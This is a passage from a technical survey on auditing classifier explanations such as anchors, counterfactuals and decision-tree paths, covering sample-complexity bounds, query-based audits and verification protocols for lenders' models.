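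Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, determine more exactly when random data are enough to check anchors. They ask how many labelled inputs a learner needs to estimate the average label in the region around each input, which gives the precision of an anchor there. Call a set of inputs separate if none lies in another's region. Learning is possible exactly when both of these numbers are finite:

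- the size of the largest separate set to which the possible classifiers can give every pattern of labels
- the size of the largest separate set in which, for some possible classifier, every input has an oppositely labelled input in its region.

Up to logarithmic factors, the sample size needed is the sum of these numbers divided by the permitted error. Even an auditor who knows the classifier may need many inputs, because the averages also depend on where real inputs lie. Suppose the auditor knows the first lender's rule and each region is a disc of fixed radius. The second number is then the count of applicants near the L-shaped boundary who are more than one radius apart. Halving the radius roughly doubles this count. With 20 features, the boundary has 19 dimensions, so halving the radius would multiply the count by about 2^19, or more than 500,000.

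This supports the negative result of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, but it also limits how much of the data can lie in very small regions. Locality is a minimum, so a single tiny region can make it extremely small. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues prove that inputs whose regions each cover at most a fraction λ of the data together make up at most 2λ times the size of the largest separate set. If that set has 1,000 members, inputs whose regions each cover less than a millionth of the data make up at most 0.2 percent of it. An auditor who cares about typical explanations could ignore these inputs.

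### Auditors who choose their own inputs

An auditor who can query the classifier avoids much of this difficulty. The auditor can check an anchor by generating inputs inside its box instead of waiting for applicants to fall there. A bound in *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) implies that about 740 queries are enough to estimate the anchor's precision to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, however small the box is. The auditor must still generate realistic inputs, which is difficult if the box contains almost no real ones.

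Yadav and colleagues also study how explanations can help audit the model itself. Their auditor checks whether a model is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing only that feature can change the label. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the label changes in one pair in 1,000, the auditor needs to test a few thousand pairs to be reasonably sure of finding such a pair.

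As with copying a linear model, one nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance is enough to show which features the model uses, because it changes exactly those with non-zero weights. Anchors can add nothing in the worst case, because a truthful anchor may extend only in directions that reveal nothing new about the boundary. Typical anchors were much more useful in a test on census data, where they more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model to a given accuracy.

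For decision trees, the provider explains each label by giving the path through the tree. The auditor may need to explore every node in the worst case, but usually needed far fewer queries. In trees with up to 15 levels, the results were:

| Dataset | Nodes | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
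| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

The method stops when the feature appears in a path. This can give a false alarm, because a tree may test a feature and then reach the same label on both sides.

These savings assume the provider is truthful. If the provider answers every query with a model other than the real one, no auditor can detect this from the answers alone, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. If the labels are correct but the explanations may be false, verifying anchors can take more samples than the anchors save. Detecting an error of size Δ in an anchor's precision takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while random testing for a feature that matters in a share Δ of pairs takes on the order of 1/Δ. For Δ = 0.01, these are about 10,000 and 100 samples, ignoring constant factors.

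An auditor can check a counterfactual's label with one query, but verifying that it is the nearest counterfactual is much harder. Finding a closer input whose label differs from the original input's disproves this, but sampling closer inputs without finding one does not prove it. Queries therefore cannot confirm that a counterfactual is the nearest, which is what makes it informative for unrestricted classes of classifiers.

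### Debugging and fuller access

Günther and colleagues do not conclude that uninformative explanations are useless. In debugging and exploratory analysis, an explanation can suggest something to test. When LIME gave a large weight to the word "Posting", a developer could remove the word from other posts and see whether their labels changed. The explanation does not need to guarantee anything, because the developer relies on the test. A refused applicant who cannot query the classifier cannot run such a test.

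The worst-case classifiers in these proofs may also be unlike those that training usually produces. Yadav and colleagues' experiments support this for audits of linear models and trees. But Günther and colleagues' negative results apply whenever the recipient cannot rule out such classifiers, even if the provider is honest and has not deliberately built a strange one. As a remedy, Günther and colleagues suggest accompanying an explanation with information about the classifier's complexity, such as a limit on how fast its score can change. A lender could also state that its tree has only two levels, though a lender willing to disclose that could often publish the whole tree.

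Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users who see only decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a complex model's explanations are true. They call for independent auditors with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data. An auditor with the full model could check explanations using exact solvers, at least for trees and forests. Providers may resist this to protect their intellectual property. Yadav and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

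*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to reduce the auditor's work. The model's owner claims that a certain share of generated inputs meet a yes/no criterion, and the auditor checks a small part of the evidence. For a margin of g, an honest owner performs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g. With g = 0.01, that is about 10,000 and 100 evaluations, ignoring constant factors. An anchor's precision is such a share, so the protocol could in principle verify it, given a way to generate realistic inputs that satisfy the rule. It could not show that the anchor has no exceptions, because a few exceptions would barely change the share.
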